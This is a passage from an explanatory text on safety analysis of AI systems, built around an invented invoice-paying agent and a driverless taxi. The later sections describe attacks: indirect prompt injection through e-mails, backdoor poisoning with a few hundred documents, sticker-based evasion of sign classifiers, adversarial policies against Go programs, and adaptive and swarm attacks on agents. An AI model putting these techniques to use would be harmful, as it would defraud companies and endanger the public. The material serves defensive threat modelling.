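- H-2: The company has ordered more than one payment for the same invoice (L-1).
- H-3: Bank details are visible to someone outside the company who has no right to them (L-2).
- H-4: A genuine invoice is unpaid after its due date (L-3).

A hazard has to be a state that the system should never be in, so "The agent has access to the bank" doesn't belong on this list, because the agent needs that access to do its job. Reversing each hazard gives a safety constraint. For H-1, the constraint is that every payment order must name an account belonging to the supplier.

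The analysts draw the control structure, a diagram of who controls what and what feedback they receive. The accounts manager controls the agent by writing its instructions and switching it off, and receives the list of payments the next morning. The agent controls the supplier records and orders transfers, and the bank confirms that it has accepted each one. Leveson and Thomas note that just drawing this diagram can expose flaws. Here the manager learns of a payment only after the money has gone, and the agent's only information about who owns an account comes from suppliers' e-mails. The bank's confirmation doesn't help the agent check ownership, because a bank will also accept a transfer to a thief's account.

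*Unsafe control actions.* The analysts go through every control action and ask how it could lead to a hazard. Thomas (2013), in *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis*, lists four types, which for the action "order a transfer" might give these results:

| Type | Example | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| The controller does not give a command that safety requires | The agent leaves a genuine invoice unpaid | H-4 |
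| It gives an unsafe command | The agent orders a transfer to an account that the supplier does not own | H-1 |
| It gives the command too early or too late | The agent orders a transfer to a new account before anyone has confirmed the change | H-1 |
| It stops too soon or continues too long | The agent keeps repeating an order that the bank has already accepted | H-2 |

*Loss scenarios.* The analysts ask why the controller might take each unsafe control action. They also ask why a correct command might have the wrong effect, for instance because another program changes the supplier's record just before the transfer. In one scenario for H-1, the agent trusts the new bank details in the latest message of an e-mail thread, updates the supplier's record and pays the next invoice. In a scenario for H-2, the bank accepts a transfer but its confirmation is lost in a short network fault, so the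 agent sends the transfer again.

From these scenarios the company can derive two requirements:

- R-1: The payment software must hold any transfer to a changed bank account until an employee has confirmed the account by calling the telephone number in the supplier's signed contract.
- R-2: The payment software must accept only one transfer order per invoice, whether or not the bank has confirmed the first.

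A first draft of R-1 might have used the telephone number in the supplier's record. But the agent can also change that number, and checking this action against the four types would show that a thief could change the telephone number in May and the bank account in June. Both requirements apply to ordinary software outside the model, so engineers can test them without predicting what the model will do with every e-mail. Engineers could do this analysis without deciding whether the misleading e-mail came from a careless supplier or a thief, but a thief's choices need further work, and an extension called STPA-Sec exists for that purpose.

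Hazards of this kind also occur in physical systems. In *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support*, Stefanakos, Bradley and colleagues (2026) analysed a two-armed robot that holds patients in position for breast X-rays. They combined STPA with a method for working out what would happen if each flow of information were missing, unwanted, early, late or wrong. Many of the hazards they found came from bad timing, premature actions and people or software misreading the system's state. Several of these hazards led to new safety requirements for the robot. The methods direct attention to timing, so the result doesn't show how common such hazards are compared with those caused by broken parts.

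STPA has gaps too. Its diagrams usually leave out purely physical relationships, such as a battery mounted next to something that burns, and it doesn't estimate how often anything will happen. It identifies the order to pay a thief as unsafe, but not which e-mails would make the model give that order. Finding those e-mails requires analyzing the model's own weaknesses.

### Insufficiencies and ISO 21448

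A model can have weaknesses, called insufficiencies, even when nothing in it is broken. They do no harm until a triggering condition, such as low sun behind a pedestrian, exposes them. ISO 21448, *Safety of the intended functionality*, is the car industry's standard for preventing such accidents. *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality* (2025) describes how engineers use the standard to build tests. They define the operating conditions, look for triggering conditions within them, and turn the resulting scenarios into concrete tests with criteria for passing. The standard also covers foreseeable misuse by people.

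ISO 21448 divides scenarios into four areas according to whether they are safe and whether the developers know about them:

| | Known | Unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | Area 1: A pedestrian uses a crossing in daylight, and the taxi has stopped in many such tests | Area 4: A street performer crosses on stilts. Nobody has thought of this, but the taxi would stop |
| Unsafe | Area 2: The sun is low behind a pedestrian, and the developers know that the detector misses people | Area 3: Someone carries a mattress across the road. The detector would miss them, and nobody knows |

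The developers try to find the scenarios in area 3, which moves them to area 2, and then make them safe, which moves them to area 1. They may make a scenario safe by improving the detector or by restricting what the taxi does, for example by keeping it off west-facing streets just before sunset. According to *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025), the standard also requires them to show that the remaining risk from unknown scenarios is acceptable and to keep monitoring the system once it is in use.

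The diagram makes the areas look more distinct than they are. "Pedestrian at night" may be a known safe scenario, but it includes a pedestrian at night with a black umbrella, which may be unsafe. The area a scenario falls into therefore depends on how finely the analysts describe it. Retraining can also make a scenario in area 1 unsafe without anyone knowing. For example, a detector retrained to recognise people carrying mattresses may get worse at recognising cyclists, so after retraining the developers have to repeat the tests for scenarios they had already dealt with.

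### How an insufficiency leads to an accident

Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, traces the path from a weakness in training to a violated safety goal. Applied to the mattress, it might look like this:

1. *Cause.* The training images contain hardly anyone carrying a large object.
2. *Insufficiency.* The detector has learned to recognise people mainly by the outline of the head and arms.
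3. *Triggering condition.* A woman crosses the street behind a mattress that hides everything above her knees.
4. *Model error.* The detector reports no pedestrian.
5. *Failed compensation.* A second program compares the detector's report with the lidar data, but it ignores large flat objects because most of them are advertising boards.
6. *Unsafe action.* The taxi keeps its speed and violates the safety goal of not hitting people in its path.

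This explains why a model's error alone is not a damaging failure. If the second program had stopped the taxi for any object in the road, the woman would have been safe despite the model's error. Engineers can also intervene at several points, by collecting more images, measuring how the detector performs on people who are partly hidden, or improving the checks that run while the taxi is driving.

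Burton's approach adapts the older methods. The analysts list types of insufficiency as an FMEA lists failure modes, and trace each one forward to the safety goal it could violate. When a test reveals a failure, they work back to its causes, much as in a fault tree. The step from cause to insufficiency is usually the weakest, because engineers often can't tell what a neural network relies on. The claim about heads and arms may be only a guess that fits the errors found so far. If it is wrong, new training images chosen because of it might not fix the weakness.

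### Turning a hazard into a requirement on the model

Developers of a pedestrian detector can't tell how good it has to be from a hazard such as "the taxi is moving and its picture of the road is missing a pedestrian". Shahbeigi and Hawkins found little systematic work on deriving requirements for a learned component from the hazards of the whole system. Two assurance frameworks from York, one for autonomous systems and one for their learned components, call for such requirements but give no detailed guidance on writing them. Burton points out that "detect a pedestrian in the road" doesn't specify which features make something a pedestrian, at what distance and with how much of the person hidden the detector must find one, or how many misses in a row the system can tolerate.

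Simple physics can supply some of the numbers. At 40 km/h the taxi covers 11.1 metres a second. Suppose it needs half a second to process a detection and apply the brakes, which takes 5.6 metres, and then slows at 6 metres per second squared, which takes another 10.3. It therefore has to detect a person from at least 16 metres away. The camera takes ten images a second. If a person is 25 metres away when the detector should first see them, and it misses five images in a row but succeeds on the sixth, the taxi has covered at most 6.7 metres and the person is still about 18 metres away. The taxi stops with some two metres to spare. The requirement might then read:

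> Within 25 metres, in the stated operating conditions, the detector must not miss a pedestrian who is at least 80 cm tall and at least half visible in more than five consecutive images.

The phrase "consecutive images" matters because a requirement that limited only the average miss rate would accept a detector that never recognises certain people. Such a detector might recognise 19 people out of 20 in every image and the twentieth in none. Its average miss rate would be 5%, but a vehicle relying on it would run over one person in 20. A detector with the same average miss rate, but whose misses were independent from image to image, would miss a person in all six images of a given run about once in 64 million.

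Burton writes the general form of such a requirement as a contract: for every input *i*, *A*(*i*) ⇒ *G*(*i*, *M*(*i*)). *A* is the set of assumptions, such as those about distance and weather, *M*(*i*) is the system's output, and *G* is the guarantee that the output must meet. Because nobody can check every input, ISO 21448 asks for an acceptance criterion, which amounts to a minimum probability that *G* holds when *A* does. Guarantees can cover the model's confidence as well as missed objects. For example, about 80% of the detections that the model gives a confidence of 0.8 should be correct.

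The requirement on the detector leads to requirements on its training data. Shahbeigi and Hawkins report that such data is commonly required to be relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. The taxi's developers would need enough images of small children at 25 metres in every kind of light that the operating conditions allow. They would also need a rule for labelling borderline cases, such as a person on an electric scooter, because people can be inconsistent about them. In an experiment that the survey cites, people who labelled the same web pages twice, four weeks apart, agreed with their own earlier labels only 81% of the time. Pedestrians are probably easier to label than web pages, but the rare cases that matter most for safety may not be.

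Someone also has to explain why meeting the detailed requirement would prevent the hazard. Requirements engineers call this a satisfaction argument, and the stopping-distance calculation is a simple example. Writing the argument down helps to reveal cases it doesn't cover, such as a child who steps out from behind a van 12 metres ahead. A taxi travelling at 40 km/h can't stop in that distance, however good its detector is, so the company needs another requirement that limits the taxi's speed beside parked vans.

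Tests can show that a requirement was wrong. In *From Failure to Alignment*, Bennaceur, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026) varied the size, clothing and direction of pedestrians and the weather in a driving simulator. They found cases in which an automated braking system failed to brake properly for small children, for people crossing from left to right and in bad weather. In their framework, developers can respond to a failure by changing the system, the requirement or the stated assumptions about the system's surroundings. A taxi company could legitimately assume there will be no thick fog if its taxis stay in the depot when it is foggy. Excluding people under 1.2 metres tall from the operating conditions would let the company meet its requirement on paper, but it would not fix the failures with children, who would still cross the road.

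### Whether the list of hazards is complete

No method guarantees that analysts have found every hazard, as *Safety* states. Siddique (2026), in *The Competence Shadow*, argues that nobody can verify that a hazard list is complete before a system goes into use, and that five experienced engineers would draw five different fault trees for the same system. He gives no experiment to support the figure, but the general point is plausible, since engineers divide up systems differently and have seen different accidents.

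Abdulkhaleq and Wagner compared the methods directly. They split 21 students into three groups of seven. Each group used FMEA, fault trees and STPA once, each time on a different system: the doors of a train, a car's anti-lock brakes or an aircraft's collision-avoidance system. The averages were:

| | STPA | FMEA | Fault trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the safety requirements that the groups reported | 44% | 33% | 23% |
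| Share of the types of requirement covered | 70% | 60% | 30% |
| Minutes needed | 116 | 94 | 88 |

STPA produced the most requirements and the greatest variety, but it also took the longest. There were only nine group reports, all from students with little experience of safety analysis. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner call the first row "recall", but its three values add up to 100%. Either no two groups working on the same system reported the same requirement, or the total counted duplicates. Either way, the row doesn't measure how close anyone came to a complete list.

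Leveson and Thomas go further, writing that in every comparison STPA found all the causes that the older methods found and many more, at much lower cost. Leveson developed the method and both teach it, and the students' times suggest that it costs more, at least for beginners. The case for using STPA on software and interactions between parts, which it was built to examine, is stronger than the case for dropping the other methods. The taxi company would still want a fault tree to see which combinations of failures would disable its cars' brakes.

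Comparing the hazard lists of two independent teams can give a rough estimate of how many hazards both missed. Suppose one team finds 40 hazards and the other finds 30, with 20 on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's hazards. If it also found half of all hazards, the total is 60. The teams have found 50, so about ten remain. But if the teams have similar backgrounds and overlook the same things, their lists might share 28 hazards. The same calculation then gives a total of about 43, of which they have found 42. The combined list looks almost complete, although it contains fewer hazards than in the first case.

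A more modest check is whether the analysts have filled in every part of the method's structure. *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) proposes a formal way of writing loss scenarios, partly so that reviewers can find gaps. The check can reveal that nobody considered a late transfer. But if the analysts left a controller out of their diagram, such as a program that tidies supplier records overnight, there will be no blank entries to show that its actions are missing.

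### Language models as hazard analysts

Companies have begun to use language models to draft fault trees, FMEA tables and STPA results. Siddique reviews several early studies with mixed results, including one in which experts had to correct about half of the unsafe control actions that ChatGPT-4 proposed. Current models are much stronger, so that figure is a poor guide to their accuracy, but Siddique worries mainly about how a draft affects the people who review it. If a draft for a care robot concentrates on collisions and mechanical faults, engineers may check those carefully and never ask what a patient with dementia might do. He assumes, in a theoretical model, that engineers who start from a draft spend 60 to 70% of their effort checking it, which leaves less time to look for what it omits. Nobody has yet measured this for hazard analysis. As an easy remedy, he proposes that engineers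 write their own list before asking the language model what they have missed.

*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) describes an STPA tool designed to prevent omissions. For every control action in the diagram, the tool creates a slot for each of the four types of unsafe control action, and the language model must either fill the slot or justify leaving it empty. The tool also checks for typical faults, such as citations of unverified standards and constraints too vague to test. But the language model draws up the losses, hazards and control structure freely, so if it leaves out a controller, the tool creates no slots for that controller's actions.

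To test the tool, the researchers had it analyse its own design and counted how many of 21 principles for such tools appeared in the result. A pair of strong models recovered 18 and a weaker pair 12. The choice of model therefore matters, although the researchers had written the principles themselves and detected them by matching words. In an earlier experiment, coverage of another set of principles had seemed to jump to 100%, but the jump disappeared when they repeated the experiment under controlled conditions. When comparing the output of different models, an early version of the tool reported total disagreement between models that had only given the same controllers different names. An analyst who counts the overlap between two lists of hazards could make the same mistake and greatly overestimate how many are missing.

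A simulator can test some of a model's proposals without relying on a reviewer's judgement. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026) describes a system that generates room layouts with features such as clutter or narrow passages and runs a robot's navigation software in them. If the robot violates a safety boundary, the engineers have found a scenario from area 3. Neither a reviewer's opinion nor a confidently worded draft changes that result, but the simulator can only expose hazards that its designers enabled it to represent.

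For hazards that no simulator covers, people still have to compare lists, and language models make that comparison harder to interpret. If both teams in the earlier example start from a draft by the same model, the hazards in the draft will appear on both lists, and those it omits may appear on neither. The large overlap would suggest that hardly any hazards remain to be found, even if the draft missed many. The teams should therefore finish their own lists before either sees the draft.

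## Adversarial manipulation: describing the attacker

The rule that the payment software must hold any transfer to a changed bank account works against both a careless supplier and a thief, but many other decisions depend on which of the two the company expects. If the agent ignores an e-mail, a thief will reword it and try again, but a supplier who forwarded last year's invoice by mistake won't. To judge whether the agent is hard enough to fool, the company has to describe who would try to fool it, what they could send it and how often.

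### What counts as manipulation

Only intent separates adversarial manipulation from bad luck. A branch that hides half a stop sign may produce almost the same camera image as a strip of tape in the same place. But an attacker can put the tape at the junction where a missed sign would do the most harm, and can replace it overnight after the city removes it.

Misuse by the owner differs from manipulation by an outsider. If a director tells the agent to pay invoices from a shell company that she owns, nobody has deceived the agent, and the remedy is to audit the director. In a jailbreak, which falls between the two, a user words a request so that a model breaks its developer's rules. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes this from prompt injection, in which an outsider tries to make the system act against its user. The company has little reason to jailbreak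 its own invoice agent, so its main worry is prompt injection through e-mails and attachments.

A thief who steals the company's banking password doesn't need to fool the agent. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the current edition of NIST's taxonomy (AI 100-2), leaves such ordinary hacking to existing cybersecurity taxonomies. It covers attacks that exploit the statistical, data-based nature of learning systems, and excludes flaws such as inaccuracy that appear without an attacker. Real thieves mix methods. One might use a stolen password to take over a supplier's mailbox, then send the agent a misleading message from it.

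An analyst also needs to cover attacks that the taxonomy leaves out because they exploit nothing specific to machine learning. A well-made false invoice may be one such attack, since it might fool a clerk as easily as the agent. Someone still designed it to make the agent pay the wrong person, and the money is as hard to recover as after any other attack.

### Writing a threat model

A threat model is a stated account of who might attack, what they want, what they know and what they can reach. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, list four elements that researchers commonly use: goal, knowledge, capabilities and strategy. For a system that acts unchecked, it helps to divide capabilities into access, budget and number of attempts, because an attacker may be rich in one and poor in another. Here is one threat model for each invented system:

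| | Saboteur against the taxi | Thief against the invoice agent |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Make a taxi drive through a junction where it should stop | Get a payment sent to an account the thief controls, and empty the account before anyone notices |
| Knowledge | Published research and the types of sensor on the roof, but not the detector itself | Which commercial language model the agent uses and when a certain supplier sends invoices, but not the agent's instructions |
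| Access | Anything on the street, but none of the taxi's computers | E-mail, including the real mailbox of one supplier |
| Budget | A few hundred dollars and several weekends | $5,000 and a month of work |
| Attempts | About ten designs, each of which 150 taxis a day pass until someone removes it | About 20 e-mails before somebody becomes suspicious, but thousands of rehearsals on a rented copy of the model |

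The table deliberately leaves out the attacker's strategy. If the company wrote that the thief "hides instructions in an attachment", its testers would probably concentrate on attachments and not test what happens when the instructions are in the body of the e-mail.

Vassilev and colleagues call an attack *white-box* if the attacker knows everything about the system, *black-box* if the attacker knows little or nothing, and *grey-box* in between. Both attackers in the table are grey-box. Researchers often test against a white-box attacker anyway, because it shows how the system performs in the worst case. Relying on secrecy is also risky, because a company can replace a leaked password in a minute but may need months to remove a weakness from a model once outsiders learn about it.

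Apruzzese and colleagues object that this picture focuses on the model, which is only one component of a deployed system. Outsiders often can't observe the model and may not know whether their input reached it. They might see a reaction hours later and be unable to tell what caused it. The thief has this difficulty when writing to the company, because an e-mail that the agent ignores looks much like one it hasn't yet processed. Rehearsing on a copy avoids part of the problem, so the two kinds of attempt need separate entries.

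A system usually needs more than one threat model. *FRAME* (Shapira, Shigol and Shabtai, 2025) rates attacks on learning systems using a questionnaire that the system's owner fills in about one particular attacker, such as an employee, a customer or an outsider. The method combines the feasibility of each type of attack for that person, the severity of the result, and success rates from published experiments. At the invoice company, the owner would fill in a separate questionnaire about a bookkeeper who can edit supplier records. The success rates are the weakest of the three inputs, because a published experiment may have used an older model or a less persistent attacker.

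### Where an attacker can get in

The NIST taxonomy sorts attacks by stage, aim, capability and knowledge. An attacker may aim at availability (taxis stand still all over the district), at integrity (the agent pays the thief) or at privacy (suppliers' bank details leak). For models that generate text or images, the taxonomy adds misuse, meaning that someone gets round the developer's restrictions. The main routes into the two invented systems are these:

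| Stage | Type of attack | What the attacker controls | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Data poisoning | Part of the training data | Someone adds mislabelled photographs to a public collection that the taxi company uses |
| Training and use | Backdoor poisoning | Part of the training data and a later input | The photographs teach the detector to overlook anyone wearing a certain symbol |
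| Supply | Model poisoning | The model's parameters | A supplier's employee alters the language model before delivery |
| Use | Evasion | An input or a physical object | Stickers change how a camera system classifies a road sign |
| Use | Indirect prompt injection | Text that the model reads during its work | An invoice contains instructions meant for the agent |

Backdoors are hard to find by testing because the model behaves normally until a trigger appears, and the testers don't know the trigger. They may also be easy to install. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues trained language models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. About 250 poisoned documents were enough to backdoor models of every size, although the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. In the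 main experiment, the trigger only made the models produce gibberish. Teaching a model to redirect payments might take more documents, but an attacker who can publish 250 web pages can probably publish 2,000.

The invoice company can do little about poisoning directly, because it bought its model ready-made. It can demand a cryptographic signature to check that the delivered file is the one the supplier released. The signature would reveal tampering during delivery, but not earlier poisoning of the supplier's training data.

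The success of physical evasion attacks depends heavily on the details of the experiment. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2018), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, put black and white stickers on a real stop sign. A road-sign classifier, a neural network, classified it as a different sign in all the laboratory images and in 84.8% of video frames filmed from a moving car. But that network only had to name the sign in images that already showed one. When Lu, Sibai and colleagues tried such signs on two standard detectors, which search a whole street scene for objects, both still found the stop sign. Members of the first team then designed stickers and posters specifically for a detector, which missed the sign in most frames.

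None of these experiments involved a complete driverless taxi. The invented taxi has a stored map, which may show the stop sign even if the camera system misreads it. Stickers that hid a pedestrian from the cameras would be more dangerous, because no map shows where people are walking. The lidar might still detect the person, however.

### How a weak player beats a superhuman Go program

Attacks on programs that play the board game Go show unusually clearly that excellent average performance doesn't protect a system from manipulation. KataGo, a freely available program, plays far better than any human. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a second program solely to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. The attacking program could query KataGo's network to predict its replies, so the attack was at least grey-box. It won more than 97% of its games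 against KataGo running at superhuman settings.

Even a beginner can beat the attacking program at Go. It beats KataGo by getting it to form a ring of stones around one of the attacker's groups, then slowly surrounding the ring. KataGo doesn't detect the threat to the ring until it is too late to save it. The same method worked against other strong Go programs that the attacker had not trained against, and one of the researchers learned to use it without a computer's help. Games against ordinary strong opponents had not revealed the weakness, and random testing would be very unlikely to produce such a position.

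KataGo's developers responded by adding positions from the attack to its training. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested that defence and two others, each time training a new attacker against the defended program:

- Against the KataGo version trained on positions from the attack, the new attacker won 91% of games.
- The researchers also alternated between training the defender against the latest attacker and training a new attacker, for nine rounds. The final attacker still won 81%.
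- They replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a different one, a vision transformer. The attacker won 78%.

Some of the defences stopped the original attack, so replaying the old games in a test would have shown a large improvement. Most of the successful new attacks were again variations on the ring. The developers therefore could not reliably prevent a kind of mistake they already knew about, even in a game with simple, fixed rules.

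The Go attackers' great advantage was unlimited practice against an exact copy of the target. The saboteur in the threat model doesn't have the taxi's detector. If the saboteur got a copy through a leak or from a scrapped taxi, their position would be much closer to that of the Go attackers, and the company would have to revise the threat model.

### Testing a defence with an adaptive attacker

An adaptive attacker knows the defence and changes the attack to suit it. Nasr and colleagues examined 12 published defences for language models, most of which had let through almost no attacks in their original tests. Many of those tests replayed attacks from earlier work or used standard attack programs without adjusting them to the defence, so they did not measure how well the defence would resist an adaptive attacker.

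The researchers used a program that repeatedly proposed an attack, observed how the defended model responded, scored the result and used the score to write a better attack. They tried several search and training methods and also held an online competition with more than 500 participants. Most of the defences failed more than 90% of the time. Two of them tried to keep the model following the user's request, one by marking trusted text and the other by repeating the request after the untrusted text. A standard set of fixed attacks succeeded against them as rarely as 1% of the time, but the adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time against both.

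Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers ample computing power because they wanted to know whether each defence could be broken, not how much it would cost to break. A defence that failed their test might therefore still be useful to a company facing a thief with $5,000. The company would need an adaptive test with roughly that budget to find out, since replaying old attacks wouldn't show this for any budget.

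### What attacks on software agents have found

Red-teaming means attacking a system with its owner's consent to find its weaknesses. In March and April 2025, almost 2,000 people competed for $171,800 in prizes by attacking agents built on 22 language models. According to *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), participants made about 1.8 million attempts in 44 simulated settings, and more than 60,000 succeeded. Attacks hidden in outside material that the agent read succeeded 27.1% of the time, compared with 5.7% for attacks typed directly into the conversation. Hidden attacks are a particular risk for the invoice agent because its work consists of reading outside material.

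The next large competition focused on this indirect route. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports about 272,000 attempts by 464 participants against 13 models. To succeed, an attacker usually had to make the agent take a particular harmful action and leave no sign of it in the final message to the user. In total, 8,648 attempts succeeded. The success rate was lowest against Claude Opus 4.5, at 0.5%, and highest against Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 8.5%.

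Participants found at least one way to break Claude Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 settings that counted, and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. For every model, the number of successes rose roughly in line with the number of attempts, so participants were still finding successful attacks when the competition ended. Attacks that had broken Opus 4.5 also worked on each of the other models between 44% and 81% of the time, whereas attacks found on the weakest models rarely worked on the strongest. An attacker who doesn't know which model a company uses would therefore do better to develop attacks against the most robust model available.

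The attackers could see the whole conversation up to the point where their text would appear, and they knew the exact action they had to cause. Real attackers know less, and Dziemian and colleagues describe the success rates as an upper limit for single-message attacks. The study didn't cover attackers who send a second message after seeing how the agent answers the first.

Newer models do much better against attacks of this kind. The competition's organisers have held further rounds, which the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists up to August 2026. *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents* (2026) describes 140 multi-step attacks on agents running Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4. None worked, and neither did another 40 attempts using techniques from earlier papers. These results are encouraging but weaker than they look, because even if each attack had a 1% chance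 of success, 140 independent attempts would all fail about one time in four. A real attacker would also have gone on to try other methods after these failed.

Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, gave the task of trying something new to other language models. They built 100 scenarios in which an agent carries out an ordinary request, such as booking a tutor, and the last piece of data it receives contains the attacker's text. The attack counts as successful if the agent then performs one specific, unrelated action with the correct details, such as recording a blood pressure. Sixteen attacking agents worked in teams of two. They could see each other's best results, share notes and make up to 20 attempts each, or 320 in total per scenario. With Gemini 4 Argon as the attacker, the shares of scenarios in which the defending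 model held out were:

| Defending model | After 150 attempts | After all 320 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 87% | 66% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34% | 10% |
| Kimi K3 | 5% | 1% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 1% | 1% |

When three weaker Gemini models did the attacking, Gemini 4 Argon withstood 150 attempts in every scenario. A developer with only those attackers would have reported perfect resistance. An agent can also become less secure without anyone changing it, because a better attacking model becomes available. *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* argues for a similar reason that security tests have to keep changing. The paper is an account of the competition with 464 participants by CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI systems.

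The swarm experiment probably overstates the danger to a company in some ways. The Google DeepMind researchers had switched off the protections that normally surround the Gemini models. The actions were also mostly harmless, and a model that records an unrequested blood pressure might still refuse to pay a stranger. Kurakin and colleagues chose such actions to measure whether a model ignores instructions from outsiders, separately from whether it recognises a crime. They point out that an attacker may be able to build a harmful result from harmless steps. An attacker might, for example, change a supplier's telephone number in May and its bank account in June. In a smaller test with the protections switched on, a swarm using a weaker model broke Gemini 3.6 Flash in 6 of 80 scenarios within 25 attempts.

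### The arithmetic of repetition

A low success rate per attempt gives little protection if the attacker can keep trying. If each attempt succeeds with probability *q*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ. For *q* = 1% and *n* = 300, this is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. The table includes the lowest and highest rates that Dziemian and colleagues report, 0.5% and 8.5%:

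| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 300 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 26% | 63% |
| 0.5% | 5% | 39% | 78% | 99% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | 95% | over 99.9% |
| 8.5% | 59% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

Treating attempts as independent is convenient, but it can overstate or understate the attacker's chance of success. Sending the same failed e-mail 300 times is not much better than sending it once. Some goals may also be out of reach however often the attacker tries, as 24 of the 37 settings were for the people attacking Opus 4.5. But attackers also learn from failure, which can make later attempts more likely to succeed. In the swarm experiment, attacks on Gemini 4 Argon had succeeded in 13 of 100 scenarios after 150 attempts. If every attempt in every scenario had had the same independent chance, the total after 320 attempts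 would have been about 26, but it was 34. With only 100 scenarios, some of that gap could be luck, though we would expect such a gap when attackers share what they learn.

In the taxi example, the attempts to count are the saboteur's ten designs. The taxis all run the same detector, so a sticker that fools one will probably fool the next, and 150 passing taxis are far from 150 independent attempts. But once a design works, it endangers every taxi that passes until someone removes the sticker.

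For the invoice agent, the thief's ability to test messages in advance matters more than the number of e-mails sent. If the thief could send only 20 untested messages, each with a 1% chance of success, the company would have an 18% chance of losing money. A thief with a copy of the model can fail hundreds of times in private and send only a message that worked. When Dziemian and colleagues repeated successful attacks on the same models, at least half worked again on the more robust ones. The thief's success rate should be lower because the copy lacks the company's own instructions. Even so, blocking a sender after a few suspicious e-mails would stop far fewer thieves than the 1% rate suggests.

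### Whether real attackers use such methods

Many security professionals think that researchers worry about the wrong attacks. Apruzzese and colleagues argue that real attackers mostly guess, use simple tricks and bypass the model if that is cheaper. They found that of 88 papers from leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021, 63% dealt with computer vision and 80% used standard benchmarks in their experiments. Companies gave low priority to the attacks that researchers study. The head of AI at Sophos, a security firm, asked why he should prioritise them when so many ordinary attacks already got past detection. On this view, no system is foolproof, and a defence is worth having if it raises the attacker's costs by more than it costs the defender.

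In 2023, activists in San Francisco immobilised some driverless taxis by placing traffic cones on their bonnets, which required no knowledge of neural networks. Someone who wants to cause a crash can simply remove a stop sign, which would also endanger human drivers. An elaborate sticker designed to fool the taxi's vision system would appeal mainly to a saboteur who wanted to attack many taxis without being noticed, and the taxi company may reasonably consider such people rare.

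The argument fits the invoice agent less well. In the competitions, people broke agents by writing text and didn't need to calculate anything about the model's internals, so an attack on a language model may require only a simple trick. Apruzzese and colleagues' evidence also dates from 2022, when companies used machine learning mostly to filter spam or detect malicious files, and few systems could send money.

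Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, put the economic argument into a formula. A robust model, one that is hard to manipulate, usually makes more ordinary errors. Let *A* be the normal model's accuracy, *a* the share of inputs that are attacks, *z* the accuracy that the robust model gives up and *k* the cost of a successful attack divided by the cost of an ordinary error. Raff and colleagues assume that every attack on the normal model succeeds, while the robust model gets attacked inputs wrong only as often as any others. Leaving aside the cost of training, the two models are then equally good when

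*k* · *a* · (*A* − *z*) = (1 − *a*) · *z*.

The left side is the attack damage that robustness prevents, and the right side is the cost of the extra ordinary errors. If both kinds of error cost the same (*k* = 1), this simplifies to *z* = *a* · *A*. For a model that is 95% accurate and faces attacks in 1% of cases, the robust version has to be at least 94.05% accurate to be worth using. Training it may also take 100 to 1,000 times as much computation. Raff and colleagues conclude that most companies should not build a robust model, except where attacks are frequent or cost far more than ordinary errors.

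The invoice agent falls under the second exception. Suppose one e-mail in 10,000 is an attack, but a successful attack costs 1,000 times as much as an ordinary error, such as a late payment. With *A* still at 95%, the company could give up as much as 8.6 percentage points of accuracy in exchange for robustness. If a successful attack cost the same as an ordinary error, it could give up less than 0.01 points.

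Full automation changes this calculation because it can raise both the acceptable loss of accuracy and the savings from a robust model. Suppose a clerk used to telephone suppliers about changed accounts and caught 90% of successful attacks but no ordinary errors. The average cost of an attack was then only 100 times that of an ordinary error, and the acceptable loss of accuracy was about 0.9 points instead of 8.6. A clerk who caught 80% of both attacks and ordinary errors would not have changed the acceptable loss, but would have cut the savings from a robust model to a fifth while the cost of training it stayed the same. A robust model that was too expensive for a company with a clerk may therefore pay for itself once the clerk has gone.

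The number of attacks also changes, although the formula treats it as fixed. Suppose the thief spends $5,000 on preparing a message that has a 30% chance of misleading the agent into paying out $40,000. The expected takings are $12,000 if nobody checks the payment, but only $2,400 if a clerk stops 80% of such payments, so the attack is profitable only without the clerk. If many companies buy the same agent, the thief can also reuse the message at almost no extra cost. Records from the years when clerks released the payments are therefore weak evidence that attacks will remain rare after the companies stop checking.

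The company doesn't necessarily have to make the model itself robust. Raff and colleagues recommend looking first for changes to the rest of the system. For example, the company could hold payments to changed accounts until someone has telephoned the supplier. This would stop the theft even if the thief's message fooled the model every time, unless the thief could also answer the supplier's telephone. The taxi company has fewer such options because there is no time to check with anyone in the second before a collision.

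## Analysing accidents and attacks together

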